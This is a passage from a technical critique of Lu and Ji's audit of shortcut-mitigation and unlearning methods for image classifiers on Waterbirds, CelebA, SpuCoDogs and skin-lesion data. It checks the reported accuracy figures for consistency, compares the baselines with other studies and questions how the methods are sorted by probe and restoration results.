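| Standard training | 11.8 | 4.5 | 62% |
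| A-NegGrad+ | 38.9 | 10.7 | 72% |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3 | 47.3 | 6% |
| DFR | 81.3 | 72.1 | 11% |

After balanced retraining, the network misclassifies half of its worst group, but amplifying the background barely changes that error rate. It resembles the hypothetical classifier C, which ignored the background and was bad at recognising water birds. If Lu and Ji balanced the groups by discarding images, the network had at most 224 training images, which could explain why it recognises birds poorly. The good restoration result is less certain than it looks, because a closed gate would also leave the accuracy unchanged.

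Standard training shows the floor effect because its worst-group accuracy starts too low to fall far. The drop of 7.3 points is smaller than that of GroupDRO or DFR, but it is well over half of the starting value. Most of the rise in the conflict shortcut rate must have come from land birds on water, which make up 78% of the conflicting test images. If water birds on land were the worst group both before and after, accuracy on land birds on water fell by about 44 points, none of which showed up in worst-group accuracy.

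DFR's numbers are inconsistent, although they look like another case of the two measures disagreeing, with worst-group accuracy dropping only 9.2 points and the conflict shortcut rate rising 38.2. Worst-group accuracy still limits the conflict shortcut rate after amplification. At 72.1% accuracy, the rate can be at most 27.9%, so it cannot have risen by 38.2 points even if it started at zero.

At least one of the three DFR figures must therefore be wrong, unless Lu and Ji computed them on different images. If the starting accuracy and the rise are right, worst-group accuracy fell by at least 19.5 points, more than twice the reported drop. If the starting accuracy and the drop are right, DFR still classifies 72.1% of its worst group correctly with the background tripled, far more than balanced retraining does on ordinary images. The published figures do not show which of these is true, so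 they are poor evidence about whether DFR decouples the background on Waterbirds.

### CelebA: three popular methods are no more stable than standard training

In Lu and Ji's test on CelebA, GroupDRO, DFR and JTT lost between 23.7 and 26.8 points, compared with 22.8 for standard training. The standard deviations are 3 to 6 points, so the test does not show a clear difference between the four. The three methods could still be better choices than standard training if they start from much higher scores. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, standard training scored 44.8% on CelebA and GroupDRO scored 87.6%. Subtracting Lu and Ji's drops from those scores would leave 22.0% and 63.9%, though this is only an illustration because the networks were different.

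Balanced retraining lost only 2.7 points of accuracy. GroupDRO also uses the training images' group labels, so access to those labels cannot by itself explain the difference. The gap between the two methods is much smaller on the other measure, where the rates rose by 9.8 and 12.3 points. Nearly all conflicting images in the standard CelebA test set show non-blond women, so these rises would mean that roughly 970 and 1,220 more of those images were labelled blond. Amplification on CelebA therefore affects balanced retraining more than its accuracy suggests.

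*BiasFlow* provides an independent check with a ResNet-18 and two different stress tests. The first keeps the encoder fixed and fits a new decision layer to the biased training data. The second continues standard training of the whole network on those data for 30 more passes. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The penalty pulls together the average features of men and women within each hair colour.

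| Method | As trained | New decision layer | 30 more passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.9 | 40.0 | 40.9 |
| JTT | 81.1 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| DFR | 80.6 | 42.2 | 43.7 |
| GroupDRO | 86.3 | 40.7 | 42.6 |
| DFR with penalty | 81.9 | 44.4 | 63.5 |
| GroupDRO with penalty | 88.0 | 64.1 | 44.4 |

Without the penalty, the advantage over standard training nearly disappeared in both tests. Fitting the new decision layer to balanced groups instead gave a worst-group accuracy of about 79% to 84% on every encoder. For these networks, the data used to fit the decision layer mattered far more than the method used to train the encoder.

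The penalty helped GroupDRO in one test and DFR in the other, which suggests that passing one stress test doesn't guarantee passing another. The DFR result varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 12.7 points), and nothing in the experiment explains why the pattern reverses.

These results agree with ART that GroupDRO, DFR and JTT leave a shortcut that can return on CelebA. They are weaker evidence of a leftover link, because training on biased data teaches the shortcut as well as reviving it. The continued training resembles a relearning test but lacks a reference network that had never learned the shortcut, so the two effects cannot be separated.

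### Dogs and skin lesions

Across the nine methods, the two ART measures, the drop in accuracy and the rise in the conflict shortcut rate, are more closely correlated on SpuCoDogs (0.95) than on CelebA (0.89) or Waterbirds (0.64). If the conflicting groups in SpuCoDogs are equal in size, that would help explain the difference, because neither group could dominate the pooled rate.

Standard training lost 31.4 points of worst-group accuracy on the dogs, and its conflict shortcut rate rose by 32.0. Balanced retraining was again the most stable, losing 2.2 points of accuracy while its conflict shortcut rate fell by 10.0. GroupDRO, DFR and JTT each lost about 11 points, a third of the loss under standard training, so here they did make the network more stable.

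Of the three methods, only GroupDRO's conflict shortcut rate fell, by 4.3 points, so its lost accuracy looks less like a returning shortcut. Either an aligned group got worse, or one conflicting group got worse while the other improved by more. The rate rose by 15.6 points for DFR and 11.3 for JTT, but JTT's two starting scores on the dogs cannot both be right.

Three of the unlearning methods did worse than standard training. A-SCRUB lost 45.8 points, A-SalUn 44.4 and A-NegGrad+ 36.2, and their rates rose by 34 to 44 points. A-SSD lost 21.0 points, less than standard training but nearly twice as much as GroupDRO.

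The methods rank differently on the skin-lesion test, where date stamps are correlated with melanoma. Lu and Ji tested every photograph both with and without a stamp, so the groups cover every combination of lesion type and stamp presence.

Balanced retraining was again largely stable. DFR had the largest drop in worst-group accuracy, 31.8 points, followed by A-SSD with 17.9. GroupDRO and A-NegGrad+ got worse mainly by making extra melanoma diagnoses on stamped photographs. That error increased less for A-SCRUB and A-SalUn, the two worst methods on the dogs.

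DFR's drop is hard to attribute to the stamp. There are several lesion types, each split by stamp, so the worst group may be one that was already difficult to classify, and ART can push difficult images into any wrong class. The melanoma errors are better evidence of the stamp's effect. Since each photograph exists in both versions, a stricter measure would count only the lesions that the classifier labels melanoma when stamped and something else when clean.

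### Baselines far below those of other studies

Lu and Ji's networks start from an unusually poor baseline on Waterbirds. The table compares their worst-group accuracy, in percent, with results from three other studies that trained a ResNet-50.

| Study | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and Ji | 11.8 | 81.3 |
| Octadion and colleagues | 51.0 | 81.2 |
| *Peel, Don't Whack* | 74.1 | 92.2 |
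| *BiasFlow* | 79.0 | 91.3 |

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, compare their 51.0% with a published 72.6%. They attribute such gaps partly to a deliberately simple training setup and a different evaluation set. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, report 73.2% for standard training, which is closer to the usual figure.

Holding out some of the rare conflicting images as audit data cannot fully explain Lu and Ji's score of 11.8%. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), standard training scored 74.9% when trained on the full training set and 33.4% when trained without any conflicting images. Kirichenko and colleagues got 38.4%, also without conflicting images. Something else about Lu and Ji's training must have made their network depend so heavily on the background, perhaps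 its length or regularisation.

The original network's errors come mainly from its decision layer, which weights the encoder's features badly. DFR reuses the encoder unchanged and reaches 81.3%, so the features represent the birds reasonably well. Unlearning methods try to repair the trained network, whereas balanced retraining starts again from the pretrained weights. A starting network that relies so heavily on the shortcut may therefore put the unlearning methods at a particular disadvantage. With a baseline near 75%, they would have less of a shortcut to remove, and their ranking could change.

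The other data sets raise similar doubts. Luo and colleagues count about 163,000 training portraits in the usual version of CelebA, roughly ten times as many as Lu and Ji used. Small changes to a method can also affect its score. When Luo and colleagues ran DFR on CelebA with a single balanced sample and no penalty on the weights, it scored 62.8%, compared with 88.3% in the original paper.

Lu and Ji's results therefore show convincingly that a method can score well and still leave a shortcut that ART can amplify, but they are much weaker evidence for how the methods rank. Repeating the audit on networks with ordinary baselines would be the obvious way to test how much of the ranking holds.

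### Sorting methods by probe and restoration

Lu and Ji's four-way sorting by probe and ART needs two thresholds. They count an attribute as clearly readable if the probe's accuracy is above 70%, and a restoration effect as substantial if worst-group accuracy drops by more than 15 points:

| | Drop of 15 points or less | Drop of more than 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy of 70% or less | Deleted | Possibly missed by the probe |
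| Probe accuracy above 70% | Decoupled | Suppressed |

The paper calls a suppressed shortcut "restorable". It describes the thresholds as rough guides, and its plot omits standard training and balanced retraining.

The linear probe's accuracy is above 70% for all seven remaining methods on all three data sets, so only two of the four states are possible, and which one applies depends only on the drop in accuracy. The next table shows each method's state. Where there is an arrow, the second state comes from applying the same 15-point threshold to the rise in the conflict shortcut rate.

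| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | decoupled → suppressed | suppressed → decoupled | decoupled |
| DFR | decoupled → suppressed | suppressed | decoupled → suppressed |
| JTT | decoupled → suppressed | suppressed | decoupled |
| A-NegGrad+ | suppressed | suppressed | suppressed |
| A-SCRUB | suppressed | suppressed | suppressed |
| A-SalUn | decoupled → suppressed | suppressed | suppressed |
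| A-SSD | suppressed | suppressed | suppressed |

Seven of the 21 placements count as decoupled when measured by the drop in accuracy, but only three do when measured by the rise in the rate. Six placements change with the measure. Only GroupDRO and JTT on SpuCoDogs count as decoupled by both measures, and the JTT figures there are suspect.

In four of the six changes, the rise was within one standard deviation of the threshold, so another set of training runs could easily reverse them. The other two are DFR and A-SalUn on Waterbirds, whose rates rose by 38.2 and 39.4 points. DFR's Waterbirds figures are inconsistent with each other, so only A-SalUn's placement clearly changes.

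Results for standard training show why the drop in accuracy is the less reliable criterion. On Waterbirds, a probe reads the background with 85.0% accuracy and worst-group accuracy drops by 7.3 points. By Lu and Ji's thresholds, the shortcut would count as decoupled, even though the network misclassifies 88% of its worst group. The conflict shortcut rate rises by 35.9 points, which correctly indicates that the shortcut is not decoupled. However, on CelebA the rate gives almost no information about blond men, so a shortcut should count as decoupled only if the method passes on both measures.

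Both thresholds are arbitrary. A fixed drop means something different for a network that starts at 20% than for one that starts at 80%, and the placements also depend on the chosen amplification strength.

### Retraining the decision layer on amplified features

Lu and Ji fitted new decision layers to a mixture of ordinary and amplified A-NegGrad+ features. These layers kept the conflict shortcut rate low under ART, but their effect on worst-group accuracy was less consistent. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with ordinary features first and amplified features second.

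| | Original decision layer | New decision layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 38.9 → 10.7 | 52.8 → higher than 52.8 |
| CelebA | 81.8 → 46.1 | 50.6 → 71.1 |
| SpuCoDogs | 70.6 → 34.4 | 79.2 → 74.8 |

The new layer succeeds most clearly on the dogs, where it is more accurate than the old layer on ordinary features and loses 4.4 points under amplification, compared with 36.2 for the old layer. It also improves both scores on Waterbirds, but 52.8% is still far below the 81.3% that DFR reached by fitting a decision layer to balanced groups on a different encoder.

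On CelebA, the new layer loses 31.2 points on ordinary portraits, a severe drop because these are the images the classifier would actually be used on. Even if we compare each layer's result in its worse condition, the improvement is only from 46.1% to 50.6%.

The new CelebA layer gains 20.5 points when the shortcut is amplified, so it still responds to something along the shortcut direction. Lu and Ji interpret the result as decoupling, but a fully decoupled layer should give the same answers with or without amplification. The layer may have overcorrected and now treat being a woman as evidence against blond hair, which would help on conflicting portraits. Or the direction may contain some information about hair colour, so amplifying it strengthens the correct answer. Accuracy on the aligned groups would help distinguish these explanations, because amplification should lower it if the layer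 has overcorrected.

The experiment also tests the new layer with the same kind of edit it was trained on, much as PEEL's edit test used edits from its own training. Resistance to ART is therefore close to what the layer was trained to do. Replacing the backgrounds in the pictures themselves, or swapping indoor for outdoor scenes behind the dogs, would be a fairer test of whether the new layer has stopped relying on backgrounds.
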